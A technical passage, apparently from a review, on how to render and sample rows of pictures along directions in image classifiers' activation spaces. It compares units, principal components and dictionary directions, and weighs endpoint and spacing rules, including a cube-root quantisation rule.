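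In the remaining measurement, Dey and colleagues showed 22 people two rows of pictures for the same component or unit, one in the correct order and one shuffled. Participants had to pick the row that changed coherently from left to right, so guessing would be right half the time. On average, they did better with principal components than with units in every layer, and the differences were largest in conv2, fc1 and fc2. The paper's abstract describes the components as significantly more interpretable.

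The ordering test avoids much of the objection to the 2020 study because it has a correct answer and the participants needed no list of attributes to look for. Still, they only had to notice a trend, not name it. A row that gradually became darker would pass even if its other content had nothing to do with brightness, and two people could choose correctly by noticing different changes.

Part of the advantage may also come from the length of the rows. Each picture was the patch nearest to a point on the row, so variation in the other coordinates can outweigh variation in the one under study, especially when the points are close together. High-variance components tend to have longer rows, and the order of their pictures may be easier to see for that reason alone. Comparing components and units with similar variances would separate the effect of length from the effect of direction.

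Dey and colleagues call PCA far from ideal because it describes curved structures in activation space with straight lines. They suggest sparse autoencoders as a next step.

### Learned dictionaries against single units

NMF and sparse autoencoders both learn a dictionary, a set of directions that can be combined to build activation vectors. Klindt and colleagues compared both with PCA, ICA and the 256 single units in an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on small photographs in ten classes. They also tried k-means, which sorts activation vectors into groups and uses the centre of each group as a direction. They scored each direction by taking the five images with the highest coordinates along it and averaging the similarity between them, using an automatic measure of how alike two images look.

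The k-means directions scored highest, averaging −0.0159 against −0.0188 for the best sparse autoencoder, in arbitrary units. But k-means may have had a built-in advantage, much as PCA has when the score is variance. A group's centre lies among many vectors that point in similar directions, so its top images are likely to resemble one another. The automatic measure was also only a rough stand-in for human judgement. When Klindt and colleagues used it to predict people's choices in an earlier experiment, its AUC was at most 0.71, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. It worked best for early layers, so they limited the comparison to one early layer.

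In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) tested whether the choice of directions changes what people can read from the images. They recruited 481 participants for three experiments and analysed the answers of the 392 who passed checks on attention and speed. Each trial showed nine images that strongly activated a unit or dictionary direction, nine contrasting images, and two further images in the middle. Participants chose which of the two belonged with the strongly activating set.

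Colin and colleagues paired each of 80 units from ResNet-50 and 80 from VGG16 with a dictionary direction. To find the direction for a unit, they took the 300 images that activated it most and used NMF to split the activations of its whole layer into ten factors. They kept the factor that was strongest in the most of those images. They preferred NMF to sparse autoencoders because its factors contain no negative weights, so they fit activations after ReLU, and because its results depend less on the settings.

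Colin and colleagues found a flaw in their first experiment. If a unit responds to fish scales, its strongest images include fish and its weakest may include dogs, so a participant can choose the fish without noticing the scales. In the other two experiments, the researchers therefore chose contrasting images from the same or related categories.

| Experiment | Network | Correct with single units | Correct with dictionary directions |
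|---|---|---|---|
| I | ResNet-50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| II, matched categories | ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| III, matched categories | VGG16 | 77.1% | 81.5% |

All three differences were statistically significant. For ResNet-50, the gap grew from 4.7 to 8.9 percentage points once the categories matched, so the flaw doesn't explain the dictionary's advantage. But Colin and colleagues looked through the trials and found that the matching had only partly solved the problem. In both networks, the dictionary directions became easier to recognise in deeper layers, while the units showed no significant trend after a correction for multiple tests.

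Easier pictures would be of little use if the directions didn't affect the network's decisions, so Colin and colleagues estimated how much the class score depended on each direction. In ResNet-50, they found no significant difference between dictionary directions and units, and in VGG16 the dictionary directions mattered slightly more.

The choice of directions also changed which network looked more interpretable. With single units, the two networks were practically level. With dictionary directions, ResNet-50 was ahead by 3.6 points. To explain this, Colin and colleagues measured how strongly each dictionary direction d was concentrated on a few of the layer's p units:

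H(d) = (√p − ‖d‖₁/‖d‖₂) / (√p − 1)

where ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the weights and ‖d‖₂ is the length of d. The measure is 1 for a single unit and 0 for equal weights on all units. In a layer of four units, a direction with equal weights on two of them scores 0.59. The average was 0.40 for ResNet-50 and 0.45 for VGG16, which means that ResNet-50 spreads its directions over more units, and looking at units one by one hides more of its structure.

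Colin and colleagues interpret the lower score as greater superposition, although the abstract in their publication record describes it only as consistent with potentially more superposition. The cautious wording is better supported, because a network that represents no more concepts than it has units could still score low if those concepts lie along rotated axes.

The experiments are good evidence that a unit's responses can contain simpler parts, but they don't show that a dictionary fitted to a whole layer would do equally well, which Colin and colleagues leave to future work. They applied NMF only to the 300 images that excited a particular unit most, and chose the factor that dominated those images. If the unit responded to both eyes and wheels, the factor might represent only the eyes, so its images would be more uniform than the unit's.

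NMF succeeded here but failed on the Gabor filters. In Colin and colleagues' trials, people only had to match an image to others with high coordinates, with weakly activating images as a contrast, whereas Dey and colleagues needed to see a change along a whole row. The images at the top of a direction can be uniform even when the row isn't readable, as the eyes and wheels example showed. The 22 people in the ordering test saw only principal components and units, so we can't tell from their answers whether a row along an NMF factor or a sparse autoencoder direction would be any easier to follow.

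## How do the range and number of sampled points change what is seen?

A direction extends without limit both ways, so a row of pictures along it needs endpoints. In 2020, Dey and colleagues ended each row at the lowest and highest coordinates they had observed among a million activation vectors. Each end therefore matches the coordinate of at least one real patch, but the row's length depends on only two of the million patches.

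### Where the row ends

A Laplace distribution of scale 1 is a simple model of a direction whose coordinates are mostly near zero. It consists of two exponential distributions placed back to back, with density

f(t) = ½ e^(−|t|)

Its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41, and a share ½e^(−t) of patches lies above any positive coordinate t. The highest coordinate among n patches averages about

ln(n/2) + 0.577

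This gives 9.1 for 10,000 patches and 13.7 for a million, so the value grows with sample size just as the maximum of a single exponential does.

Fixed percentiles and multiples of the standard deviation don't drift in this way.

| Rule for the two ends | Ends with 10,000 patches | Ends with a million patches | Patches outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed minimum and maximum | ±9.1 | ±13.7 | none |
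| 0.1st and 99.9th percentiles | ±6.2 | ±6.2 | 0.2% |
| Three standard deviations | ±4.2 | ±4.2 | 1.4% |
| 1st and 99th percentiles | ±3.9 | ±3.9 | 2% |

Percentiles also vary less from sample to sample than the highest coordinate does. The highest coordinate has a standard deviation of about 1.3 across samples, whatever their size. The standard deviation of the 99th percentile is about 0.1 for samples of 10,000 patches and 0.01 for samples of a million.

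Percentiles can cut off the responses the researcher wants to see. If a direction responds strongly to only one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, at most about one patch in a thousand will show that response, and a row that stops at the 99th percentile will end before reaching any of it. Multiples of the standard deviation place the ends of the row symmetrically around the average, so the low end can fall below any value the unit can output. If a ReLU unit's activations follow an exponential distribution with average s, their standard deviation is also s, so three standard deviations below the average is −2s, but the unit's minimum output is 0.

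Dey and colleagues thought far fewer than a million activations would probably be enough. That may be true for finding the directions, but in the Laplace example a sample of 10,000 activations would make the row a third shorter.

Real units show the same slow growth. In *Gradient-Free Activation Maximization for Identifying Effective Stimuli*, Xiao and Kreiman (2019) drew random samples of different sizes from ImageNet and recorded the highest activation each sample produced in units of CaffeNet. This maximum rose almost in proportion to the logarithm of the sample size. In later layers, it was clearly lower when the same number of photographs came from only ten categories. An observed maximum therefore depends on the variety of the photographs as well as their number, so it means little unless the researcher reports both.

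### Beyond the strongest photograph

Xiao and Kreiman designed XDream to perform activation maximisation on living brains, where gradients can't be computed, so it uses a genetic algorithm. Each round, it generates 20 images from 20 codes, measures the response to each image, and makes new codes by mixing the most successful ones and randomly changing some of their numbers. After 500 rounds, the optimised image for one CaffeNet output unit produced an activation of 72.42, compared with 40.55 for the best of all 1,431,167 ImageNet photographs.

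Researchers tested about 100 units in each of four layers of seven networks. For the vast majority, they found what they call a super stimulus, an image that activates the unit more strongly than any photograph in ImageNet.

The Laplace model gives a rough idea of how far outside the data such an image lies. If the unit's activations had Laplace tails, scaled so that the expected maximum for ImageNet was 40.55, a researcher would need about 90 billion photographs to expect one that reached 72.42. The tail may change shape at higher activations, so there may be no such photograph.

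A super stimulus pushes the unit's response above its level for the strongest photographs, which shows that the response hasn't levelled off there. It's poor evidence about what the unit does in ordinary use, where activations this strong hardly ever occur. For example, the optimised image for CaffeNet's "loudspeaker" unit contains features reminiscent of loudspeakers but no realistic object. A viewer who saw only that image might think the network hadn't properly learned what a loudspeaker looks like, but among over a million photographs, the unit responds most to one of a loudspeaker.

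The super stimulus isn't a natural end for the row either. In later layers, searches that started from a unit's best photographs reached somewhat higher activations than those that started from its worst, so some searches must have stopped short of the true maximum. A super stimulus added to a row should be set apart from the other images, with its activation printed beside it, so that it doesn't look like one more step of the same size.

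### How many points

A grid of m evenly spaced points over a range of length R has gaps of R/(m − 1). Over the range from −13.7 to 13.7, the gaps are 0.88 with 32 points and 5.5 with 6 points.

Suppose the pictures along this direction show dots between t = 0 and t = 2 and stripes everywhere else. The grid of 32 has two points in that stretch, at 0.44 and 1.33. The grid of six has points at ±2.7, ±8.2 and ±13.7, so its pictures show only stripes. It takes 15 points to guarantee a picture in every stretch 2 units wide. If the ends of the grid are set by the observed extremes, a larger sample also spreads the points further apart. Going from 10,000 patches to a million widens the gaps between 32 points from 0.59 to 0.88.

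Sudden changes occur in practice. *Quasi Monte Carlo methods enable extremely low-dimensional deep generative models* (2026) trains image generators whose codes have only two numbers. Each number has a fixed range that wraps around, so a row of pictures can cover every value without anyone having to choose end points. The pictures mostly changed smoothly, but abruptly at what looked like boundaries between classes. With spectrograms of gerbil calls, the pictures changed gradually along a row parallel to such a boundary and jumped along a row that crossed it. A generator's codes are not a classifier's activations, but there is no obvious reason to expect smoother changes in a network that has learned to separate classes.

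When two neighbouring pictures differ sharply, the researcher can add a point halfway between them and repeat. Three rounds narrow a gap of 5.5 to 0.7. This helps locate a boundary, but it won't find the dots, because the pictures on either side of them look alike.

The contour maps that Wang and Ponce drew from monkey neurons provide a check that doesn't depend on how the pictures look. They counted the separate loops and open lines in the contour at each of 21 levels. If the count changes from one level to the next, the map must have a peak, a valley or a saddle between those levels, unless a contour has run into the map's edge. With 21 levels, the method locates such a feature to within a twentieth of the range, though two changes between neighbouring levels can cancel out and leave the count the same.

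Each added point requires another optimisation for every component, so a row of 32 points for each of 16 components takes 512 optimisations per layer. Looking up natural examples takes less computation, but there are few near the ends of the range. In the Laplace example, only about eight patches in a million have a coordinate above 11, where the grid of 32 has four points. If the researcher shows five patches for each point, the last four sets will have to share patches or include some with lower coordinates.

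### Printing six pictures out of 32

Dey and colleagues judged by eye that 32 pictures were enough to see the differences along a direction. They printed six of them in the paper, which they said was for readability. In one figure's caption, they call these "the most informative 6".

Picking a few pictures from a larger set can create a trend where none exists. Erdős and Szekeres proved that any list of 26 different numbers contains six that, read in order, steadily rise or steadily fall. So even if 32 pictures varied in brightness at random, someone could always pick six that became steadily brighter or darker from left to right. The same holds for edge spacing, colour strength, or any other attribute that can be put on a scale.

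Nothing suggests that Dey and colleagues chose their pictures in this way, and they also published an interactive demo of their results. But a printed row of selected pictures is weak evidence of a trend, because a random row could also appear to show one and the selection may leave out pictures that don't fit.

Choosing the pictures by a rule set in advance removes the problem. With 31 points, the researcher could print six evenly spaced pictures: the 1st, 7th, 13th, 19th, 25th and 31st. With 32 points, six evenly spaced pictures can't include both ends, because 31 gaps don't divide into five equal parts. Printing every picture at a smaller size would be better still for a reader who wants to look for exceptions.

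### What happens to the other coordinates

Along a row a(t) = μ + tv, every coordinate except one stays at its average. Dey and colleagues choose each point in a space of, say, 16 components, with 15 of them at zero, and then map it back to the full activation space. For principal components, this mapping also sets everything outside the 16 to its average.

A patch with the average value in every other coordinate would be very unusual. Suppose a layer has 512 independent coordinates, each with a Laplace distribution of scale 1. The squared distance of a patch from the average is then about 512 × 2 = 1,024, so nearly all patches lie about 32 from the average. The points in the row lie at most 13.7 from it, closer than practically any real patch, even though the coordinate at each end is the most extreme in the data. Real layers have far fewer independent directions, so their patches lie closer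 to the average, but the effect remains.

When coordinates depend on one another, the row can also pass through combinations that no input produces. Suppose the loop traced by the ten curve units were a circle of radius 10 in a plane. Its average would be the centre, and a row through the centre would meet the loop only at t = −10 and t = 10. At t = 0 the row gives (0, 0), but real curves whose first coordinate is 0 give (0, 10) or (0, −10). A picture of (0, 0) might show no curve, or a blend of several orientations.

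An alternative is to start from a real activation vector h and change only its coordinate along v:

h′ = h + (t − s)v

where s is the coordinate that h already has. All the perpendicular coordinates keep the values of an actual patch. Starting from (0, 10) and moving to t = 5 gives (5, 10), which lies 1.2 outside the circle, whereas the row through the average gives (5, 0), which lies 5 inside it. However, at t = 10 the shifted vector is (10, 10), 4.1 outside the circle, while the point (10, 0) on the original row lies exactly on it. Shifting is therefore safest over short distances, and a researcher who wants a high coordinate should start from a patch that already has a fairly high one.

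Shifting also takes more work, because five starting patches produce five rows instead of one. But the viewer can then see whether the direction has the same effect on an eye as on a wheel, which a single row through the average can't show.

Researchers make a similar choice when they change a language model's activations to steer its output. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares two ways of moving from one concept to another in 50 steps. One follows a straight line between the two concepts' average vectors and replaces the prompt's whole activation vector at every step. The other follows a curved surface that the activations lie near, changing only the 64 leading principal components and keeping the rest of the prompt's vector. Because the methods differ in both the path's shape and how much of the original vector they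 keep, a difference in the model's behaviour alone can't show which matters. Testing a straight line within the same 64 components would separate the two effects.

A researcher might draw the other coordinates at random instead of fixing them, but then has to watch the vector's length. If k coordinates each have standard deviation σ, the length of the random part is about σ√k. With σ = 1, that is 2 for four coordinates and 10 for a hundred. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that locate concepts in activation space, therefore tries ten values of σ for each concept and model. It keeps the value for which the most random points have lengths within the range found in real activations.

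Wang and Ponce controlled length more strictly in their grid of images for the monkeys. In their generator, the length of a code mainly affects the image's contrast, so they kept the length fixed and chose codes on a sphere. A realistic length is necessary but not sufficient for a vector to be realistic. In a layer where every patch gives either (4, 0) or (0, 4), the vector (2.8, 2.8) has about the right length but matches no patch.

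### From a row to a map

The activation atlas in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* takes its points from the data instead of from chosen directions. It uses a million activation vectors, each from a different photograph. UMAP, an algorithm designed to keep similar vectors close together, places them on a plane. Carter and colleagues then lay a square grid over the plane, average the vectors in each cell, and use feature inversion to draw a picture of each average. They can also draw a cell larger when it contains more vectors.

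For layer mixed4c of InceptionV1, animal heads fill one corner of the map. Fur and the backs of animals appear below them, followed by legs on various kinds of ground, then bare ground, which shades into beaches and water. Each cell also shows the name of the class it most supports. Carter and colleagues find this class by taking the dot product of each activation vector with the gradient of each class score and averaging the results over the cell. In early layers, these labels are fairly arbitrary, because a texture alone is weak evidence of the class.

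An atlas covers only the range of the data, so there are no end points to choose, but its contents depend on which photographs supplied the vectors. The people in the map have a uniform skin colour, and Carter and colleagues suspect this reflects the training images. They found that 100,000 vectors were often enough for an atlas. Making an atlas is less demanding than finding a stable maximum, because one extra vector hardly changes the average of a well-filled cell.

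The size of the cells matters more. With a million vectors, a 20-by-20 grid averages 2,500 per cell, and a 320-by-320 grid about ten. Large cells hide features that only a few of their vectors share. If 90 patches of fur give (4, 0) and ten patches of whiskers give (0, 4), their average is (3.6, 0.4), and the picture will show fur. Smaller cells could separate the whiskers from the fur, but only if UMAP has placed them apart. Carter and colleagues compare choosing the cell size to choosing the bin size of a histogram, and say that a wrong choice can hide important features. Some of their maps switch to smaller cells as the viewer zooms in.

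Small or sparse cells are noisier because they average fewer vectors. The average of ten vectors has about a third of the random deviation of a single vector, and a cell with only one vector shows all the peculiarities of that patch. Feature inversion can produce an equally crisp picture in either case, so the viewer can't tell a common pattern from a single odd patch unless the drawing shows how many vectors each cell contains.

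The layout is partly arbitrary. Changing UMAP's settings can rearrange the map a great deal, and t-SNE, a similar algorithm, may arrange it differently. Similar features also appear in unrelated places on the maps of different layers. Carter and colleagues tried to avoid relying on the layout by grouping the vectors directly with k-means and other clustering methods, but they judged by eye that the resulting pictures were harder to interpret.

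In one version of the atlas, which compares two classes, an activation's horizontal position shows how much more it supports one class than the other, and t-SNE determines only the vertical position. For "grey whale" and "great white shark", the shark side included a pattern that resembled both a shark's teeth and the red stitching on a baseball. When Carter and colleagues pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the network classified it as a great white shark. For "frying pan" and "wok", a pattern like noodles lay on the wok side but nearer the middle, and pasting noodles onto a photograph of a frying pan had a weaker effect.

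They then tried ten such patches on 1,000 training images of each original class. About two in five images changed to the intended class, and about half did when the researchers chose the best corner and size for the patch. They also pasted in patches of random noise, to check that the effect didn't come just from covering part of the object. The result supports their reading of these patterns, but they picked the examples by hand and tested only one network, so the success rate can't be generalised to an arbitrary cell of the map.

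## Should the points be spaced evenly or follow the density of the data?

An activation atlas takes its points from the data, but for a row along one direction a researcher has to choose them. After fixing the two ends, the researcher can divide the range into equal steps or the patches into groups of equal size. These methods give very different rows when most coordinates lie near zero.

### Two ways to fill a range

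Even spacing puts m points at

t_k = min + k(max − min)/(m − 1), for k = 0, 1, …, m − 1

where min and max are the ends of the row. Density-matched spacing puts them at

t_k = F⁻¹(k/(m + 1)), for k = 1, 2, …, m

F(t) is the cumulative distribution, the share of patches whose coordinate is t or lower, and F⁻¹ turns a share back into a coordinate. In practice, the researcher sorts the observed coordinates and reads off values at regular intervals down the list. With six points, one-seventh of the patches lie below the lowest point, one-seventh above the highest, and one-seventh between each pair of neighbouring points.

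The density-matched formula leaves out the lowest and highest observed coordinates. To include them, the researcher replaces k/(m + 1) with k/(m − 1) and lets k run from 0 to m − 1.

Papers often call even spacing "uniform sampling", which can also mean drawing points at random from a uniform distribution. Over a range of 27.4, an even grid of 32 points has gaps of 0.88. With 32 random draws, the largest gap averages 3.4, counting the gaps at the two ends, and the draws almost never include the endpoints. Random draws can therefore miss a change that an even grid would show.

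The Laplace distribution of scale 1, with a million patches and ends at ±13.7, gives these rows of six:

| Spacing | Points | Part of the range that they span |
|---|---|---|
| Even | ±2.74, ±8.22, ±13.7 | 100% |
| Density-matched | ±0.15, ±0.56, ±1.25 | 9% |
| Density-matched, including the ends | ±0.22, ±0.92, ±13.7 | 100% |

About 94 per cent of the patches lie between −2.74 and 2.74, where the even row has no pictures. The density-matched row has all its pictures there, but two-sevenths of the patches lie beyond its outermost points. Adding points extends this row slowly, because the highest of m points is at ln((m + 1)/2). With 32 points the row reaches 2.8, and it would need nearly 1,900 to get halfway from zero to the end of the range.

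For a ReLU unit, the density-matched formula can fail by giving every picture in the row the same target. The curve unit 3b:379, for example, outputs zero in 89 per cent of cases. The shares from 1/7 to 6/7 are all below 0.89, so F⁻¹ returns zero for all six pictures. The researcher could make one picture for zero and apply the formula only to the positive activations, or use pre-activations instead.

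An advantage of density-matched spacing is that it doesn't depend on the scale used for the activations. If a unit's activations run from 0 to 100, three evenly spaced points are 0, 50 and 100. On a square-root scale, they are 0, 5 and 10, which correspond to activations of 0, 25 and 100. The median patch is the same on either scale. But the next layer multiplies the activation itself by a weight, not its square root or rank, so equal steps in activation are equal steps in the unit's contribution to the next layer's sums. This is a good reason to prefer even spacing when the question is about how the network works.

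### The comparison on InceptionV1

Dey and colleagues tried both spacings in the appendix to their 2020 paper. This seems to be the only direct comparison for rows of this kind. They illustrated the comparison with the first independent component of InceptionV1's first layer, again making 32 pictures for each row and printing six. They thought even spacing between the observed minimum and maximum was more informative, because density-matched spacing put too many of the points near zero, where most activations lie.

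They judged interpretability by their own impression because they had no measure of it, so the result is more a practical tip than a finding. Their reason is plausible, though. In the Laplace example, 20 of the 32 density-matched points lie between −1 and 1, while only two of the evenly spaced points do.

The type of direction may have made the crowding worse, because independent component analysis favours coordinates far from a normal distribution. One measure of how far they are is the excess kurtosis:

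E[(t − t̄)⁴]/σ⁴ − 3

where t̄ is the average coordinate and σ is the standard deviation. It is 0 for a normal distribution and 3 for a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. *ICA Lens* (2026) measured it in language models and found that independent components had much higher values than random directions or the decoder directions of sparse autoencoders. If image classifiers behave similarly, density-matched spacing should do less badly on other kinds of direction. With normally distributed coordinates and a million patches, six density-matched points would span 22 per cent of the observed range instead of 9.

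The cosine objective that Dey and colleagues used turns equal steps along the row into unequal changes of angle. The table shows this for a direction perpendicular to the average activation vector μ. It gives the angle from μ for each point on the positive side of each row, both when μ is long and when it is short.

| Coordinate | Spacing | Angle if ‖μ‖ = 5 | Angle if ‖μ‖ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
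| 0.15 | Density-matched | 2° | 17° |
| 0.56 | Density-matched | 6° | 48° |
| 1.25 | Density-matched | 14° | 68° |
| 2.74 | Even | 29° | 80° |
| 8.22 | Even | 59° | 87° |
| 13.7 | Even | 70° | 88° |

With the long average, the even points are well spread out and the density-matched ones nearly coincide. With the short average, the three even points have almost the same target, and the density-matched row varies much more. The same two sets of coordinates could therefore lead a viewer to prefer one spacing in one layer and the other spacing in another. Using squared distance would test the spacing more cleanly.

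### The opposite result in an autoencoder

A variational autoencoder has an encoder, which turns an image into a short code, and a decoder, which turns the code back into an image. Training also pushes the codes of the whole dataset towards a standard normal distribution. In *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists*, Mehta and colleagues (2018) trained one with two-number codes on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They then decoded a 5-by-5 grid of codes in two ways.

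When Mehta and colleagues spaced the codes evenly, the pictures were extremely similar across much of the grid. The pictures varied far more when they spaced the probabilities evenly and converted them into codes with the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. They explain that spacing the codes evenly ignores their normal distribution. They judged the pictures by eye, and the example involves one model and simple images.

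Suppose the even grid ran from −4 to 4, with points at −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 for each number. Sixteen of the 25 grid points, or 64 per cent, would then have at least one number at ±4. They would be the nearest pictures only for codes with a number beyond ±3, which make up about 0.5 per cent of all codes. In a single row of five points, only two, or 40 per cent, would be at the ends. Even spacing therefore becomes more wasteful as a researcher varies more numbers at once.

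The idea of following the distribution of the codes is older. White (2016), in *Sampling Generative Networks*, traces it to the original paper on variational autoencoders, which used the same inverse normal function. White recommends avoiding very unlikely codes, but warns that matching the intended distribution isn't always enough, because a code space may contain dead zones that no training image reached.

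A similar problem arises when each coordinate is typical but the combination isn't. Dosovitskiy and Brox recorded a histogram of every unit's activations in a layer over 4,096 images, then built artificial activation vectors by drawing each unit's value from its own histogram. Their inversion network turned these vectors into low-contrast pictures, and they suggest this may be because independent draws lose the interactions between units. Doubling every activation restored the contrast. Replacing all the histograms with a single shifted and truncated normal distribution gave very similar pictures, so the exact shape of each unit's distribution seems to have mattered little. In a density-matched row, only the coordinate along v follows the data, so the rest of the vector can still be unlike any real patch.

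Another common practice with such models, described in *Analyzing Generative Models by Manifold Entropic Metrics* (2024), is to vary one number of the code over a fixed range, such as −2 to 2, and keep the others at their average. If that number follows a standard normal distribution, the range includes about 95 per cent of its values. Five evenly spaced points would be −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, while five density-matched points would be −0.97, −0.43, 0, 0.43 and 0.97. Both rows avoid the empty outer region, and the evenly spaced row shows more of the range.

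This suggests that poor end points could account for much of the trouble Mehta and colleagues saw with even spacing. Neither their comparison nor the one on InceptionV1 separates the effect of spacing from the effect of the end points, since changing the spacing also changed how far the points reached. A fairer test would use the same end points for both rows and change only the points between them.

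### Where the pictures change

If both results hold up, the most likely explanation is that the pictures change in different places. Training the autoencoder pushes its codes towards a normal distribution, so nearly all the digits have codes within 2 or 3 of zero, and the differences between digits have to be there too. The decoder is rarely trained on codes further out, and nothing in its training pushes it to draw new shapes there. Training a classifier doesn't push the coordinates along a direction to fit a normal distribution. The extreme coordinates in the rows of Dey and colleagues came from real photographs, and the rare patches at the ends may well look different from ordinary ones.

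In the Laplace example, if dots appear between t = 0 and t = 2 and stripes appear everywhere else, the evenly spaced row of six pictures misses the dots, although about 43 per cent of the patches lie in that range. The density-matched row shows three pictures with dots and three with stripes.

Now suppose the dots cover everything below t = 5 and the stripes begin above it. The even row shows the change between 2.74 and 8.22. The density-matched row shows six pictures of dots, so the viewer has no reason to look further out for stripes. This row represents most of the data accurately, since only one patch in 300 lies above 5, but researchers often most want to explain a unit's strongest responses.

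The ordering test that Dey and colleagues used to compare principal components with units would also work for comparing two spacings of one component. But it would favour rows with large differences between neighbouring pictures, so it would mainly measure how visible the trend is, not whether the pictures represent ordinary patches.

### The cube-root rule

If a row has to represent the data, a researcher could choose the six points that keep the patches as close as possible to their nearest picture. Engineers have studied the same mathematical problem since the 1940s as quantisation, which means replacing a continuous signal with a limited number of values. Applying their answer to rows of pictures is an inference, because the theory covers numerical errors and not what people see.

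Let f(t) be the density of the data and λ(t) the number of points per unit of length, so that the gaps near t are about 1/λ wide. If patches are spread evenly within a gap, their squared distance from the nearest point averages one-twelfth of the squared width. Averaging over all patches gives Bennett's integral:

D = (1/12) ∫ f(t)/λ(t)² dt, where ∫ λ(t) dt = m

One more point near t reduces D by about f/(6λ³). If that saving were larger in one place than in another, moving a point there would reduce the error further. In the best arrangement the saving is the same everywhere, so λ³ is proportional to f:

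λ(t) ∝ f(t)^(1/3)

*Mixture of Many Zero-Compute Experts* (2025) recounts that Bennett published the error formula in 1948, and that Panter and Dite used it in 1951 to derive the best quantiser. In that quantiser, a region with eight times the data density of another gets only twice as many points per unit of length. Even spacing would give both regions the same number, and spacing that matched the density would give the denser region eight times as many.

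*Distributed Functional Scalar Quantization Simplified* (2012) describes how to turn a density of points, λ, into a list of points by placing them so that every interval contains the same share of λ. This is the density-matched formula with λ in place of f. For the Laplace distribution, the cube root of e^(−|t|) is e^(−|t|/3), which has the same shape but is three times as wide. The six points are therefore three times as far out as the density-matched ones, at ±0.46, ±1.68 and ±3.76.

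The derivation assumes many points, a smooth density and tails that aren't too heavy. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) states these conditions in full. Six points isn't many, but *Distributed Quantization Networks* (2012) reports that the approximation is accurate in experiments even with moderate numbers of points. Here, solving the six-point problem exactly gives ±0.42, ±1.61 and ±3.61, which are close to the cube-root points.

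For the Laplace example, the average squared distance from a patch's coordinate to that of the nearest picture works out as follows.

| Spacing | 6 points | 32 points |
|---|---|---|
| Even | 3.98 | 0.067 |
| Density-matched | 0.59 | 0.126 |
| Cube-root | 0.18 | 0.008 |

A single picture of the average, at t = 0, would score 2, so by this measure it represents the patches better than six evenly spaced pictures do. Even spacing and density matching break even at around 20 points. With 32 points, even spacing scores better, because its gaps in the middle have become small while 6 per cent of the patches still lie beyond the outermost density-matched points. Dey and colleagues made 32 pictures per row but printed only six, so even spacing scores better for the full row and density matching for the printed one.

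The cube-root points have the lowest error in both columns, but they stop at 3.76 in the row of six, so they would also miss the stripes above t = 5.

The best spacing depends on what the researcher has to limit. *High-resolution scalar quantization with Rényi entropy constraint* (2010) puts the three rules in one family, in which the density of points is a power of the density of the data. With squared error and a fixed number of points, the power is one-third. If the researcher instead limits the average number of binary digits needed to record the nearest point, using an efficient code, the power is zero and even spacing is best. Limiting digits makes sense for storing signals, but a fixed number of points fits a row of pictures better because the viewer has to look at every picture.

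Density-matched spacing is at the other end of the family, with a power of 1, where the limit depends only on the interval with the smallest share of the data. It would suit a researcher who requires every picture to represent at least a certain share of the patches.

### Steps of equal visible change

All these rules measure distance along the direction, but a step of 1 may change the picture a lot in one part of the row and leave it almost unchanged in another. Let g(t) be how fast the picture changes at t, according to some measure of how different two images look. Making λ proportional to g gives steps of equal visible change.

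To make the visible steps equal, a researcher can first make a dense, evenly spaced row and measure the difference between neighbours. Suppose seven pictures at t = 0 to 6 differ from one to the next by 1, 1, 4, 4, 1 and 1, which adds up to 12. A row of four pictures has three gaps, so neighbours should differ by 4. This puts the pictures at t = 0, 2.5, 3.5 and 6, with the middle two where the picture changes quickly.

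In related work on generative models, *A Geometric Perspective on Variational Autoencoders* (2022) draws codes uniformly according to distances the model has learned, instead of the plain distances between codes. Applying this to a classifier's directions is again an inference, and it needs a baseline. If two pictures of the same target, made from different random starts, differ by 0.9, most of the steps of 1 in the example may be noise. Equal visible steps can also make a sudden switch look gradual, so the coordinates have to appear beside the pictures.

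The density of the data and the rate of visible change can be combined. *Optimal Scalar Quantization for Matrix Multiplication* (2026) works with a version of Bennett's integral in which errors at some values count for more than at others. If a small step of size d changes the picture by g × d, the natural weight for a squared error is g², and the best density of points becomes

λ(t) ∝ (f(t) g(t)²)^(1/3)

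The closest published counterpart is *On High-Resolution Adaptive Sampling of Deterministic Signals* (2016). It finds that the best sampling points for a signal follow the quantisation rule with the signal's squared rate of change replacing the data density, which gives the formula above with f held constant.

In this formula, the rate of visible change affects the number of points more than the density does. Eight times as much data doubles the number of points, while pictures that change eight times as fast quadruple it. A region with a thousandth of the centre's data would get as many points as the centre if its pictures changed about 32 times as fast.

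By the same formula, density matching is best if g is proportional to f, so that the pictures change fastest where the data are densest, which may be roughly true of the autoencoder. Even spacing is best if g² is proportional to 1/f. For that to hold in the Laplace example, the pictures would have to change 1.65 times faster with every unit away from zero, and over 900 times faster at the ends than in the middle, which seems very unlikely. Even spacing is therefore hard to justify for such a direction if the aim is to represent the patches with small visible errors, but someone exploring the range may give rare patches far more weight than an average over the data does.

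### Mixed grids

The simplest way to mix the two approaches is to divide the data into equal groups and add the extremes. The density-matched row that includes its ends does this, with points at ±0.22, ±0.92 and ±13.7. It shows both the ordinary patches and the limits, but it shows nothing between 0.92 and 13.7, which is nearly half of the range. Its average squared distance is 0.80, worse than the 0.59 of the row without the extremes, because two of its six pictures represent almost no patches.

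Another option is to make each point rarer than the last by a constant factor, moving outward from the middle. In the Laplace example, the 90th, 99th and 99.9th percentiles and their low counterparts fall at ±1.61, ±3.91 and ±6.21. Outside the middle gap, these points are evenly spaced, because an exponential tail loses the same fraction of its patches over every step of the same length. The labels are also easy to understand. The rightmost picture, for example, shows a coordinate that one patch in a thousand exceeds. This row would show the stripes above t = 5 but has nothing near zero, so a seventh picture at the median would be useful.

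A third way to combine even spacing with density is to apply the recipe for activation atlases, which *Wider Networks Learn Better Features* (2019) summarises, to a single direction. Dividing the range from −13.7 to 13.7 into six equal cells and averaging the patches in each would give coordinates of about ±0.95, ±5.5 and ±10.1. The cells cover the whole range evenly, and each target sits at the average position of the patches in its cell.

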